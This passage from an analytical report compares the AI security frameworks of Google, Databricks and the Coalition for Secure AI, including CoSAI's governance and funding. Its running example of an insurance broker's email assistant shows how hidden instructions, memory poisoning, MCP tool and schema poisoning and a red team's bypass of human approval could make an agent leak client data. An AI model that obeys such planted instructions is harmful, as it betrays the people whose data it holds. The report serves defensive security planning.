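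*Training data sanitization* means finding poisoned or sensitive data and removing or repairing it. Under "What we do", Google lists filtering the training data for its own models, such as Gemini. The customer's column, for companies that train or fine-tune a model, lists two products. Sensitive Data Protection finds personal, financial and health information and can redact or mask it. Dataplex, a data management service, checks a dataset's statistics and can raise an alert if, for example, the share of missing values suddenly rises.

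If the broker fine-tuned a model on old claims, Sensitive Data Protection could remove clients' medical details first. Dataplex might detect thousands of fake claims with odd values, but it would be less likely to detect a few that looked ordinary. Curry and Beanish write that poisoning "often appears as statistical anomalies" but don't say how often. The warfarin research suggests that a small share of poisoned data can be enough, and an attacker who knew about the checks could choose values that passed them.

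The two columns divide work that SAIF had assigned to "creators" as a whole. Google cleans the original data, and the customer cleans any data it adds. The customer still has to rely on Google's assurance that the original data has been cleaned.

*Model and data access controls* limit who can reach a company's models, weights and datasets. Google encrypts customers' data by default, both in storage and on its way between data centres. The customer's column has five entries:

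| Google service | What it does | How the broker might use it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and Access Management | Gives each person or program specific permissions | Let only two analysts open the training data |
| Organization Policy Service | Sets rules for the whole company | Forbid anyone to make the data public |
| VPC Service Controls | Blocks transfers out of a defined perimeter | Stop a dishonest employee from copying the data elsewhere |
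| Confidential Computing | Encrypts data in memory while a program is using it | Keep Google's administrators from reading client files during training |
| Access Transparency and Access Approval | Logs access by Google's staff and lets the customer approve it first | Refuse a support engineer's request to open client files |

The last two entries protect the customer from the provider's own staff. Microsoft's 2019 taxonomy listed a malicious provider among the attackers, but Google's risk map does not, so the product guide covers a danger that the general framework doesn't name.

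### Counting the recommendations

The customer's column has 93 entries across the 24 controls:

| Type of entry | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud service or feature, or paid Google consulting | 77 | Model Armor |
| Google guidance, course or self-assessment | 7 | AI Literacy Hub |
| General practice, including the use of open protocols | 8 | Writing an internal AI security policy |
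| Open-source tool | 1 | TensorFlow Federated |

Some services appear more than once, such as Identity and Access Management, which fills five of the 77 places. The only open-source tool is TensorFlow Federated, which began as a Google project. It trains a model on data that stays on separate devices. All the controls have at least one Google Cloud entry except the two on policies and education, one for users and one for staff.

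Unsurprisingly, a guide to Google's cloud lists a high proportion of Google products. The larger problem for a small company is that Curry and Beanish don't rank the entries or give prices, and some features require a paid tier. One of the two red-teaming entries, a feature that simulates attacks on a copy of the customer's cloud, comes only with the Enterprise tier of Google's Security Command Center.

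In *SAIF in the real world*, Chuvakin and Stone give some help with priorities by starting from what a company wants the AI to do. They imagine an internal assistant for new employees, a public chatbot, and a customer service agent that can cancel orders. Prompt injection is a greater risk for the public chatbot than for the internal assistant, and greater still for the agent. A company with only the internal assistant could probably skip reCAPTCHA, Google's service for keeping bots out. But public access isn't a reliable guide on its own, because the broker's assistant is also internal and reads email from strangers.

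### The Databricks framework

Google publishes SAIF's controls and the product guide separately. Databricks puts the risks, the controls and its own products in one framework, the Databricks AI Security Framework (DASF). Version 1.1, by Khawaja and colleagues, divided an AI system into 12 components, from raw data to the platform everything runs on. Databricks (2025) kept these components in version 2.0, which had 62 risks and 67 controls. The current version, 3.0, adds agents as a thirteenth component and has 97 risks and 73 controls.

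Of the 35 new risks, 15 concern the agent itself, including its memory, planning and interactions with people and other agents. The other 20 concern the Model Context Protocol (MCP), with 10 for the servers that offer the tools and 10 for the agent's side of the connection.

Databricks describes how to carry out each control on its own platform and gives a product reference. It classes 17 of the 73 as working out of the box, 13 as settings to configure and 42 as things the customer has to implement. The remaining one is training for staff. These are some of the pairings:

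| General control | Databricks feature |
|---|---|
| Keep earlier versions of data (DASF 10) | Delta tables let a company go back to the data as it was before somebody poisoned it |
| Manage passwords and keys (DASF 33) | Databricks Secrets stores them, or the customer can use another company's service |
| Restrict outbound connections (DASF 56) | Egress Control limits a model's access to the internet |
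| Limit what agents can access (DASF 64) | Unity Catalog, which manages permissions, can apply those of the person using the agent |
| Log and register agents (DASF 71) | MLflow records a version of the agent, and Unity Catalog registers it |

By the measure used for Google, all 73 controls come with a Databricks implementation. Sixteen of the descriptions mention MLflow, an open-source model-tracking tool that Databricks started. A few mention tools from other developers, such as LangChain.

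The main example in version 3.0 shows where these features work well. A company gives an agent one tool for sales figures and another for restricted personnel data. An employee who isn't allowed to see the personnel data asks how executive pay affects profit margins. The agent can use both tools, so it looks up the pay figures and includes them in its answer. If Unity Catalog had applied the employee's own permissions, the personnel tool would have returned nothing.

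Databricks presents this as a case of the "lethal trifecta", which Veuve and colleagues credit to Simon Willison. An agent becomes especially dangerous when it can reach private data, reads untrusted input and can change things or communicate with outsiders. Removing any one of these three conditions stops the attack. But in the example, the employee only asked a question, and ordinary permissions would have solved the problem. Those permissions, like AWS's per-user permissions, wouldn't have stopped a hidden instruction if the assistant had read it while working for someone with access to the client list. To stop that, the broker would have had to remove one of the other two conditions, for example by blocking mail to new addresses.

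Memory poisoning is harder to match with controls on the platform. Databricks lists 17 controls for it, including single sign-on and limits on which internet addresses can connect. Neither would have stopped the attack in Microsoft's experiment, where the malicious instruction arrived in an ordinary email. DASF 72, one of the new controls, keeps an agent's memory inside Databricks and away from less secure databases, but a poisoned memory would do just as much harm there. The list doesn't include Microsoft's suggestion of requiring outside authentication before an agent can save a memory.

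Veuve and colleagues announced the six controls added in version 3.0 as "including least privilege, sandboxing, and human oversight", but the controls they cite for these all have numbers that predate version 3.0. The six new controls cover managed, custom and external MCP servers, the registration of agents and prompts, and the storage of agents' memory. Most are about using a Databricks feature for agents.

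In a few places the descriptions have little to do with security. Databricks recommends DASF 27, pretraining a language model, as a way "to beat your competition". Pretraining could have a security benefit, since a company that trains its own model knows what data went into it, but Databricks doesn't mention this. The company would also take on all the risks of being a model creator.

Snowflake's Data-Model-Agent framework also starts with the part of an AI system that customers already keep on the vendor's platform, in this case their data. Its announcement is titled *Securing the Agentic Enterprise Starts with the Data*.

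### How closely a control depends on its vendor

Databricks' *Security framework for AI agents* calls DASF "vendor-agnostic". This is fair for the risks and most of the controls' titles, but much less so for the controls' descriptions. A company that has never used Databricks could follow the control titled "Version data" using other tools. Databricks also provides a spreadsheet that maps the controls to outside standards and invites companies to adapt them.

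Training data sanitization in SAIF is a good example of a neutral control with an optional product guide. The broker could meet the control without Google Cloud by writing a short program to look for odd values in its claims. DASF 33 comes close to this within a single document, because Databricks names AWS Secrets Manager as an alternative to its own service.

Some controls depend on one company. Only Google can make its engineers ask before they open a customer's files, and only Databricks can do the same for its staff, as it does under DASF 40. Any supplier with access to customer data could offer something similar, so these controls don't limit the customer's choice of platform to one vendor. DASF 71 is different because its instructions require Databricks' own catalogue, even though another company could register agents. Neither framework contains a clear case of a security aim that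 only one vendor's architecture could achieve.

Google's 15 risks and Databricks' 35 risks for agents also include no clear example of a risk that appears only because a product exists for it. The closest is Databricks' "Repudiation & Untraceability", in which poor logging prevents anyone from tracing an agent's actions. Databricks sells a platform that does the logging, and defining a risk as the absence of a control makes the control look necessary. But companies need logs to investigate attacks, and Google's principles for agents include the same requirement. Veuve and colleagues also drew heavily on lists from MITRE, OWASP and other outside bodies.

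At least one of Google's products came after the framework. Chuvakin and Stone say Google Cloud is building AI Protection, which helps customers find and secure their AI systems, around SAIF's principles. This order makes it less likely that Google added risks to SAIF to sell that product, but it doesn't show whether either company left out risks it had no product for.

### When the product does a different job

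A vendor can also keep a general control but match it to a product that does something else. Databricks recommends that a person verify high-stakes actions before an agent carries them out, and refers readers to DASF 66. DASF 66 describes a feature that collects users' feedback on how an application performs. An employee could use it to report that the broker's assistant had emailed the client list to a stranger, but only after the email had been sent.

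Google's guide has a similar gap. Curry and Beanish list four entries for SAIF's control on user approval, and these concern logging in, passing the user's identity to other systems, and checking her permissions. A user might agree at login to let the agent act for her, but this isn't approval of a particular message. If the employee was allowed to email client files, the stranger's attack would pass every check.

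This is probably because approval screens belong to the application, which the customer builds. Curry and Beanish acknowledge that the application's developer is mainly responsible for obtaining consent. Still, a company that adopted every listed product could believe it had human approval when it didn't. Microsoft's red team got round approval easily, so customers especially need detailed instructions on it.

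### Usable instructions and the cost of leaving

The best argument for product mapping is that customers can't learn from general advice which protections are switched off. Curry and Beanish point out that Vertex AI doesn't log users' prompts or the model's responses by default, apart from some monitoring for abuse. Google Cloud's default firewall also allows all outgoing traffic. A broker told only to "keep logs" and "control the network" might assume its cloud provider was already doing both. After the theft of the client list, it could find it had no record of what the assistant had read. The product guide names the logs to turn on and recommends blocking outgoing traffic except where the company needs it.

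Mapping also shows how much work remains. The broker can see that Databricks encrypts data in transit by default, but that setting permissions for agents is among the 42 controls the broker has to implement itself. A company with one part-time security person needs this information to plan its work.

Part of the argument against mapping controls to products is that it makes a vendor harder to leave. A broker that followed Google's advice on access would set up its permissions, company rules and perimeter in Google's services, and would have to rebuild and retest all of them to move to another cloud. The difficulty would vary a great deal between products. Model Armor can screen other companies' models. Databricks runs on AWS, Azure and Google Cloud, so a Databricks customer could change clouds more easily than it could leave Databricks.

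Product mapping may also steer customers away from remedies that nobody sells. Chuvakin and Stone mention that a company may decide not to pursue a project because the risk is too great. A list of cloud services has no natural place for that option, or for leaving the assistant unable to send mail, which might be the broker's cheapest protection.

The broker could avoid some of these problems by writing down each control in its own words before looking up the product. "Nobody outside the claims team can open the training data" would still make sense if the broker changed cloud providers, and the broker could test whether it was true. The broker would also notice more easily that "a person approves every message to a new address" isn't what DASF 66 does.

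## Who founded, funds and governs the Coalition for Secure AI

Each vendor discussed so far decided what to put in its own framework. In CoSAI, many of these vendors write guidance together under a standards body's rules. How independent the insurance broker should consider that guidance depends partly on who pays for CoSAI and who votes on what it publishes.

### The founding

OASIS Open (2024) announced CoSAI on 18 July 2024 at the Aspen Security Forum, a yearly national security conference. Adkins and Venables (2024), in *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations*, wrote that Google had been trying to bring the group together "over the past year", so the effort began at about the time Google released its own framework, SAIF, in June 2023. They called SAIF a first step and argued that companies could only put an industry framework into practice by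 working with others.

CoSAI began with 14 sponsors. Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA and PayPal were the *premier sponsors*, the top tier of paying members. The others were Amazon, Anthropic, Chainguard, Cisco, Cohere, GenLab, OpenAI and Wiz.

The host, OASIS Open, is a non-profit consortium in Massachusetts that develops open standards and open-source projects, according to the news site MeriTalk. A CoSAI speaker at an event held by the analyst firm KuppingerCole said OASIS had spared the founders having to become experts in running an open project. OASIS isn't entirely separate from the sponsors, though. In September 2025, its *Board of Directors* page listed directors from Anthropic, EY, Microsoft and NVIDIA, alongside others from the University of Oslo and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory.

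CoSAI's relationship to SAIF was ambiguous from the start. Google announced that the coalition would "leverage" SAIF, but CoSAI (2024) described SAIF in its charter as separate from the project and said Google could choose to contribute parts of it. Google did so 14 months later by donating the data behind its risk map.

### What the charter includes and excludes

The charter covers security risks specific to AI systems, at every stage from building a system to running it. Its examples include model theft, data poisoning, prompt injection and membership inference. It excludes "misinformation, hallucinations, hateful or abusive content, bias, malware generation, phishing content generation" and other content safety issues.

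Suppose the broker's assistant tells a client that her policy covers flooding when it doesn't. The error is out of scope if the model made it up, which is hallucination, but in scope if an attacker planted the false claim in the training data, which is data poisoning. The client is misinformed either way, and the broker may not be able to tell which happened. The same problem arose with the fallen stop sign in Microsoft's 2019 taxonomy.

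The exclusion of phishing is also hard to apply. A criminal who asks a public chatbot to write a fake invoice to send to the broker is generating phishing content. But CoSAI's planned work, listed on its *Mission and Scope* page, includes recommendations for preventing the abuse of public language models, and writing fake invoices is one of the more obvious ways to abuse them. CoSAI could perhaps distinguish between helping defenders prepare for such emails and stopping a model from writing them, but the charter doesn't make this distinction.

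CoSAI gives no reason for the exclusions in the charter, but they may partly reflect its stated wish to avoid duplicating the work of other groups, such as the Frontier Model Forum and the Partnership on AI.

The exclusions would be hard to reverse because OASIS Open's *Open Project Rules* (2022) allow a board to clarify or narrow the project's binding scope, but not to widen it. The scope mainly limits what the project can turn into a specification or standard, so CoSAI might still be able to publish an ordinary paper on hallucinations.

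### What sponsors pay

As of August 2026, CoSAI's *Join Us* page gave these annual dues:

| Sponsor | Dues per year |
|---|---|
| Premier sponsor | $70,000 |
| General sponsor, 2,000 or more employees | $31,500 |
| General sponsor, 500–1,999 employees | $19,000 |
| General sponsor, 100–499 employees | $12,500 |
| General sponsor, 10–99 employees | $6,300 |
| General sponsor, fewer than 10 employees | $2,600 |
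| Non-profit trade association, academic body, local government agency, or national agency from a developing economy | $1,300 |

At these rates, ten premier sponsors would pay a total of $700,000 a year. The money covers administration, intellectual property management, events and publicity. CoSAI also offers sponsors prominent placement for their logos and the chance to "attract prospects" by promoting their work on its website, though it bans soliciting at its meetings.

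Companies can be influential in CoSAI without joining its top sponsorship tier. Amazon, Anthropic, Cisco and OpenAI started as general sponsors, and people from Anthropic and Cisco hold two of CoSAI's four chairs.

### Who votes

Every sponsor can appoint one voting member to the Project Governing Board, whatever it pays. If the broker had 40 employees and paid $6,300, its vote would count as much as Google's. The extra money buys a premier sponsor a seat on the Technical Steering Committee, which directs the technical work. Founding sponsors can have a seat there too. CoSAI (2024) sets out the division of work in a governance document that its board updated in October 2025:

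| Body | Who takes part | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Project Governing Board | One voter per sponsor, plus one from the steering committee | Creates workstreams, controls the budget and gives final approval |
| Technical Steering Committee | One person from each premier or founding sponsor that wants a seat, plus a few from outside the sponsors | Plans the work, chooses workstream leads and votes on finished papers |
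| Workstreams | Anyone who joins and contributes | Write the papers and code |

When a workstream finishes a paper, its leads get the contributors' agreement. The committee and the board then have five days to review it, and the committee votes. If a majority of the full committee approves, the board decides whether to release it, usually by consensus. OASIS doesn't allow the board to delegate this to the committee, so the sponsors make the final decision on every official release.

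Non-sponsors are a small minority on both bodies. The committee must have at least two non-sponsor seats and at most one per active workstream, which would allow four under CoSAI's current list of workstreams. Sponsors could fill up to 19 seats, counting the 14 launch sponsors and the five later premier sponsors on the February 2026 list, if all the founders have stayed and want their seats. The board, where sponsors hold most of the seats, also chooses who fills the non-sponsor seats.

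The committee must choose its representative on the board from the non-sponsor seats. CoSAI says the rule is meant to prevent any organisation from having two votes, but it also guarantees non-sponsors one vote on a board where sponsors could have dozens. The rule may not prevent a corporate group from having two votes, as IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat were listed as separate sponsors in 2025.

OWASP, the software security non-profit, was the first organisation to get a seat on CoSAI's Technical Steering Committee without being a sponsor. Van der Veer told colleagues in March 2025 that CoSAI's board had unanimously agreed to invite it (*CosAI welcomes OWASP!*, 2025). Five months earlier, OASIS Open had introduced the committee and its co-chairs, J.R. Rao of IBM and Akila Srinivasan of Anthropic, in *Coalition for Secure AI Forms Technical Steering Committee* (2024). Both were still co-chairs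 in July 2026, according to CoSAI's GitHub page. The board's co-chairs were David LaBianca of Google and Omar Santos of Cisco, so all four co-chairs came from founding sponsors.

### Taking part without paying

Anyone can read CoSAI's drafts in its public repositories, and anyone with a GitHub account can comment or report a mistake. To propose new text, contributors must sign a contributor licence agreement, which lets CoSAI publish their work on open terms. If they are contributing on behalf of an employer, the employer must sign as well. If the broker's security manager found a gap in CoSAI's advice on email assistants, she could report it immediately, but she might need the company's signature before she could propose a rewrite.

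A *maintainer*, who acts as an editor, would then decide whether to include her text. Contributors can also attend workstream meetings, and CoSAI doesn't require its maintainers or workstream leads to work for sponsors. She could therefore lead a workstream without the broker ever paying dues, but she couldn't vote on whether to publish the workstream's papers unless the board gave her one of the non-sponsor seats.

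Time may be a bigger obstacle than the rules. Committee members lose their vote if they and their alternates miss two meetings in a row without notice, and have to attend two more to get it back. A large vendor can pay someone to attend as part of their job, while a university researcher or the broker's only security manager would have to fit the meetings around other work.

### What CoSAI can turn into a standard

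CoSAI is an *open project*, OASIS's name for a program that develops code, specifications and other documents under open-source licences. Its board can publish any paper as an official release, but that doesn't make the paper a standard. If CoSAI wanted to make a standard out of its AI Shared Responsibility Framework, it would have to go through several more steps:

1. The board approves the text as a draft specification, after giving contributors at least 14 days' notice.
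2. OASIS checks that the text follows its rules, and the board approves it as a *project specification* by a special majority, which is harder to reach than an ordinary one.
3. Three parties submit statements that they have used the specification. The board can then nominate it as a candidate OASIS Standard, again by a special majority.
4. OASIS holds a public review and asks its wider membership for consent.

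CoSAI needs the consent of OASIS's members to complete the last step, which makes the text eligible for submission to bodies such as ISO. Those bodies would make their own decisions about it.

A specification differs from an ordinary paper in two practical ways. Every sponsor on the board promises not to enforce any patent that a company would necessarily infringe by following the specification, even if the sponsor wrote none of it. The board also can't designate one implementation as exclusive or privileged. For example, a CoSAI specification could require a filter on a model's inputs, but the board couldn't make Google's Model Armor the only approved way to comply. Databricks had no such restriction when it wrote a control that requires its own catalogue.

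### Membership since 2024

CoSAI grew quickly in its first year. CoSAI's *OASIS Coalition for Secure AI Welcomes EY, Protect AI, Trend Micro* (2024) announced four more premier sponsors and 16 more general sponsors in September, only two months after the launch. The general sponsors included Dell, Mozilla and Thomson Reuters as well as several security start-ups. Two more security companies entered the top tier in June 2025, as CoSAI's *Coalition for Secure AI Welcomes Palo Alto Networks and Snyk* (2025) reported. The table sorts the premier sponsors by their main business:

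| Main business | July 2024 | September 2024 | July 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, cloud services and software | Google, IBM, Microsoft | Google, IBM, Microsoft | Google, IBM, Microsoft | Google, IBM, Microsoft |
| Social media and AI | – | – | – | Meta |
| Chips | Intel, NVIDIA | Intel, NVIDIA | NVIDIA | NVIDIA |
| Security products | – | Protect AI, Trend Micro, Zscaler | Palo Alto Networks, Protect AI, Snyk, Trend Micro, Zscaler | Snyk, Trend Micro, Zscaler |
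| Accounting and consulting | – | EY | EY | EY |
| Payments | PayPal | PayPal | PayPal | PayPal |
| **All partners** | 14 | More than 30 | More than 45 | More than 40 |

Companies that mainly sell security went from none of the six premier sponsors to five of the eleven within a year, becoming the largest group in the top tier. The coalition had included security specialists from the start, with Chainguard and Wiz as general sponsors, and Google, IBM and Microsoft also sell security products.

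Security companies were also numerous among the general sponsors. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Marks First Anniversary* (2025) includes comments from 17 general sponsors, and at least eight of them, such as HiddenLayer and Lasso Security, mainly sold security. Companies that wanted publicity may have been more willing to comment, so the share among all general sponsors could be lower. One of the eight, Opal Security, linked its interest in CoSAI to its product, which tracks customers' AI agents.

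By July 2025 Intel had moved from the premier to the general tier. Meta joined as a premier sponsor on 3 February 2026, and the list in OASIS Open's *Meta Joins Coalition for Secure AI as Premier Sponsor* (2026) no longer included Palo Alto Networks or Protect AI. OASIS's announcements did not explain these changes. The stated number of partners also went from "more than 45" to "more than 40", which suggests a decline, though both phrases would be accurate for 46 partners.

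OASIS Open's *Cisco Donates Project CodeGuard to Coalition for Secure AI* (2026), published six days later, lists the same ten premier sponsors. Muncaster's *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* (2026) reports that NVIDIA, one of the sponsors, launched a separate group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, in July 2026.

### How broad the coalition is

OASIS describes CoSAI as bringing together experts from industry, government and academia, but none of the sponsors that OASIS and CoSAI named in these announcements was a university or a government agency. Universities could have a full vote on the board for $1,300 a year, so cost can't be the main reason for their absence. They may see little point in paying when their researchers can contribute for free. A national agency from a rich country doesn't qualify for the lowest rate, but it could also let its staff contribute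 without becoming a sponsor.

Customers have a little more representation. PayPal, a premier sponsor since the launch, mostly needs to secure the AI it uses, whereas most of the others sell AI or ways to protect it. Logitech and Thomson Reuters joined as general sponsors. All three are large companies with their own security staff, and they can demand more from a supplier than a small insurance broker can. The named sponsors include no company like the broker, which would have reason to ask for advice that one part-time employee could follow.

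The Coalition for Secure AI is mainly a coalition of companies that sell technology, including competitors such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Board members have equal votes, so small companies have more power than they would if votes depended on dues. Other people can help write the guidance, but the companies decide what becomes official.

Sponsors' employees also lead much of the writing. In July 2025, Josiah Hagen of Trend Micro and Vinay Bansal of Cisco led the workstream for defenders, and Adversa AI, a security start-up, co-led the one on agents. Some of the material originated with sponsors, including Google's risk map and Cisco's CodeGuard, a set of security rules for AI coding assistants. Outsiders may still have contributed a good deal. OASIS requires CoSAI to keep its contributions public and to record who made them, so readers can check the history of a particular paper.

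## What the Coalition for Secure AI has produced

CoSAI divides its technical work among four workstreams:

| Workstream | Its question | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Software supply chain security | How was a model made, and has anyone tampered with it since? | Papers on supply chain risks and on signing models (September 2025) |
| Preparing defenders | What should security teams invest in as attackers and businesses use more AI? | A general paper for defenders; an incident response framework (October 2025) |
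| AI security risk governance | How can a company assess and manage the risks of its AI products? | The CoSAI Risk Map (September 2025), which the other workstreams also use |
| Secure design of agents | How should developers build agents that stay secure? | Principles (July 2025); papers on the Model Context Protocol (January 2026) and agents' identities (March 2026) |

CoSAI started in 2024 with three workstreams, on supply chains, defenders and governance. It announced a new workstream on 26 June 2025, according to its *News & Blogs*. This was presumably the one on agents, since CoSAI has only four workstreams and the agents one published its principles three weeks later.

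The governance workstream has been slower to publish than the others. CoSAI planned for it to produce a checklist, a scorecard and a rubric for deciding whether a company is ready to launch an AI system. CoSAI's *Security Guidance & Thought Leadership* (2026), a list of its latest work as of March, includes two items from each of the other workstreams and none from governance. The AI Shared Responsibility Framework came out later and covers some of the same topics.

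### The principles for agents

CoSAI (2025) announced three principles for "secure-by-design" agents. Agents should be governed by people who are accountable for them, have strict limits on what they can do, and leave records that let others verify what they did. Google had published similar principles two months earlier.

CoSAI wants companies to set rules for agents in advance and save human review for high-risk or unusual events, whereas Google wanted agents to ask people for approval before any critical or irreversible action. CoSAI argues that too many requests can tire reviewers and turn a safeguard into "security theater". It also objects that waiting for people slows agents down, which is a problem for companies that sell them. But Microsoft's red team later showed that CoSAI's worry about tired reviewers was justified.

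CoSAI also asks developers to plan how an agent will fail. It could stop completely, or fall back to a few predictable functions. The insurance broker could apply the principles to its email assistant like this:

1. Before choosing a model, agree with the suppliers who is accountable for what.
2. Forbid the assistant to send the full client list to anyone, and have an employee approve any message to a new address.
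3. Let the assistant open only the files it needs for the current message.
4. If the software that checks addresses breaks, let the assistant keep drafting replies but stop it from sending them.
5. Log what the assistant read, planned and sent.

The stranger's hidden instruction would probably fail at the second or third step, and the logs would show the attempt. The broker would need its suppliers' help only with the first step.

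Security teams can't yet use all of CoSAI's advice, although CoSAI describes it as immediately usable. Under one principle, teams should continuously validate that an agent's behaviour matches its intended purpose, but CoSAI also lists "real-time alignment verification techniques" among the problems that still need research. The broker can check whether the assistant is emailing a permitted address, but it can't reliably check whether the assistant is doing what the employee wanted.

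### Threats to the Model Context Protocol

Anthropic developed the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects models to outside tools. Suppose the broker makes its client records available through an MCP *server*, a program that offers tools to AI applications. The assistant connects to the server and retrieves a list of its tools, with a plain-language description of each. The model reads the descriptions, chooses a tool and fills in the details, such as a policy number. The server runs the tool and returns the result, which the model also reads.

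An attacker can therefore reach the model through a tool's description as well as through the data. CoSAI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) promises "almost forty" threats in 12 categories, though its numbered list has 34. CoSAI classes 19 of them as conventional and 8 as known threats that take a different form in MCP or get worse there. It classes the other 7 as specific to MCP:

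| Threat | What happens |
|---|---|
| Identity spoofing | An attacker poses as a legitimate application or agent |
| Tool poisoning | An attacker puts malicious text in a tool's description |
| Full schema poisoning | An attacker changes a tool's whole definition, for example by adding a hidden field |
| Resource content poisoning | An attacker hides instructions in documents or records that the server fetches |
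| Typosquatting | A malicious server has almost the same name as a trusted one |
| Shadow servers | Somebody runs a server without the security team's knowledge |
| Overreliance on the model | A developer offers a powerful tool and trusts the model to use it safely |

If the broker's assistant fetched its email through an MCP server, the stranger's hidden text would be both resource content poisoning and prompt injection, which CoSAI classes as a known threat. CoSAI tries to separate the two by saying that prompt injection arrives in the user's prompt, but its own definition of prompt injection includes instructions hidden in resources and tool descriptions. The attack also works on assistants that don't use MCP, and typosquatting is much older than the protocol. So fewer than seven of these threats are new, although a company using MCP has to deal with all of them.

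The incidents CoSAI cites suggest that ordinary bugs deserve at least as much attention as attacks that deceive a model. In May 2025, a flaw in Asana's MCP server exposed data across organisations, affecting up to 1,000 of them. Another flaw, in a WordPress plugin on more than 100,000 sites, let attackers use MCP to gain extra privileges. Neither flaw depended on such deception. The third example did, but it was a demonstration in which researchers showed that an instruction hidden in a customer's support ticket could make a coding assistant expose private tables, because its MCP server had direct access to the database.

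Such an attack would do less damage if developers followed CoSAI's advice to give each tool one narrow job and not rely on the model to enforce security rules. A manipulated assistant could request every client's records at once if the broker's server offered a tool that could run any database query, but if the tool could only look up one client by policy number, the assistant would need to know or guess each number.

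CoSAI also advises against passing an employee's login token, the digital proof that she has logged in, directly to other systems. It recommends that the server exchange it for a short-lived token that allows only what the task requires, such as reading records. The exchange also leaves a record of who asked for an action and how the system authorised it.

Some of the advice is unrealistic for a small company. CoSAI writes that organisations "must" run MCP servers and clients in *trusted execution environments*, hardware that shields a program from the rest of the machine and from whoever operates it. This would help if a cloud administrator tried to read the broker's records while the server was using them. It wouldn't stop the stranger's email, because the assistant and the server would both be running code the broker approved. One of the workstream's leads works for Intel, which makes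 such hardware, but CoSAI also names AMD's rival version and says the hardware can't protect against flaws in the code.

Employees of Anthropic, which created MCP, helped write and edit the paper. This doesn't seem to have led CoSAI to excuse the protocol, since the paper attributes the seven specific threats to MCP's "architecture and design decisions".

### Giving agents an identity

When the broker hires someone, it gives her an account, adds permissions as she needs them, and closes the account when she leaves. It may also have service accounts for programs that do the same job every night. In a September 2025 strategy paper, some of CoSAI's board members argued that agents fit neither kind of account. An agent can work alone for days, keep its own notes and start further agents to help it. CoSAI notes that not all its members share the paper's views.

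*Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), which CoSAI's Technical Steering Committee approved on 20 March, gives the example of an agent that uses an employee's credentials to make unauthorised changes to a company's systems. The employee then appears responsible in the logs. CoSAI recommends giving each agent its own credentials, limiting its access to the current task and recording who delegated that access.

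This wouldn't stop every attack. In the earlier leave-request example, the salary would still have gone up even if the assistant had been given its own identity and a properly recorded delegation from the manager. Ian Molloy of IBM, who co-leads the workstream, acknowledged in CoSAI's *Coalition for Secure AI Unveils New Agentic Identity and Security Research* (2026) that "credentials can be correct while outcomes are still harmful".

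CoSAI released a second paper in May 2026, *The Future of Agentic Security*, which calls this an unsolved problem. Systems can check whether an agent is allowed to do something, but they can't reliably judge what it is trying to achieve. The paper's other unsolved problem is the "semantic mosaic effect", in which an agent combines harmless pieces of information into something sensitive. For example, the broker's assistant might work out from a calendar, a seating plan and a list of cancelled meetings that a colleague is seriously ill. Each document could be open to all staff, so the assistant would break no access rule and set off no alarm.

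### How model signing works

CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) deals with supply chain attacks on models. Microsoft's 2019 taxonomy found that some public models had no checksum. A checksum doesn't help against an attacker who controls the download site, because the attacker can replace both the model and its checksum. CoSAI recommends that the model's maker add a digital signature, which others can verify but can't forge without the maker's signing key.

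Suppose the broker downloads a small model to run on its own computers. The procedure has four main steps:

1. The seller computes a *hash* of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. The seller puts all the hashes in a list, called a *manifest*, and signs it.
3. The broker checks that the signature is valid and belongs to a seller it trusts.
4. The broker computes the hashes again from its own copy and compares them with the manifest.

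If an attacker had altered the weights on the download site, the broker might see this (the hashes are invented, and real ones are much longer):

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the broker's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7c1e | 91d0 |
| Settings | 20ab | 20ab |
| Tokenizer, which splits text into pieces for the model | f943 | f943 |

The hashes for the weights don't match, so the broker should reject the model. The attacker could change the hash in the manifest to 91d0, but then the seller's signature would no longer be valid. The attacker could also sign the new manifest with a different key. That signature would be valid, so the broker would catch the attack only if it checked that the signature was the seller's.

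Signing the manifest saves the broker from checking a separate signature for each file. Because models can be very large, the software can compute the hashes in parallel. A customer that uses only some of the files can check just those. CoSAI recommends verifying a model right after downloading it and, ideally, again just before loading it.

CoSAI claims that signing "completely" eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering the model. This is true only for customers who check the signature properly. A distributor could also supply an old version with a known flaw, and the seller's signature on that version would still be valid unless the seller had withdrawn it.

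A signature also can't show that a model is safe. If the seller trained the model on poisoned data without noticing and then signed it, every hash would still match. CoSAI recognises this and describes three levels of signing. At the first, the signature shows who released the model and that nobody has changed it since. At the second, it also links the model to the earlier models it came from. The third adds signed statements, for example about the training process, that the customer can check automatically against its own rules.

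The higher levels would help a broker that fine-tuned a model it had bought. The broker could sign its own version, link it to the seller's signature and keep the seller's statements about the original training. It would still have to trust those statements, because a signature only proves who made them.

CoSAI goes too far when it writes that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability in case of failures". A signature could help a seller show that someone else altered a faulty model. But if no one altered it, the signature would be good evidence that the seller released it with the fault.

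Most small companies will get little direct benefit from signing because they use models over the internet and never download the files. The broker's original email assistant works this way, so the broker would have to rely on the seller to check that its servers were running the right model.

### Responding to an attack

CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) covers how a company should respond to an AI security incident. It adapts NIST's general advice on incident response and includes sample playbooks for attacks such as prompt injection and memory poisoning. A playbook explains how to detect an incident, judge its severity, contain it, recover and tell the people affected.

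After the theft of the client list, the broker would first turn off the assistant's access to email and replace any keys the attacker might have obtained. It would then find out how the instruction got in and test the assistant before turning it back on. In CoSAI's example, an incident commander has the final say on taking a model offline, engineers do the work, and lawyers advise. The broker might have one part-time employee serving as both commander and engineer.

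The framework goes beyond the scope of CoSAI's charter, since its incident types include biased decisions, disinformation and nonsensical outputs. The wider scope makes sense for incident response, because the broker has to correct a false answer given to a client before it knows the cause.

### From Google's framework to the CoSAI Risk Map

On 16 September 2025, OASIS Open's *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025) announced that Google had donated the data behind its framework. The data became the CoSAI Risk Map, which CoSAI promised to keep updating. Google's SAIF website has remained online with its own list of 15 risks, so the two maps can develop separately.

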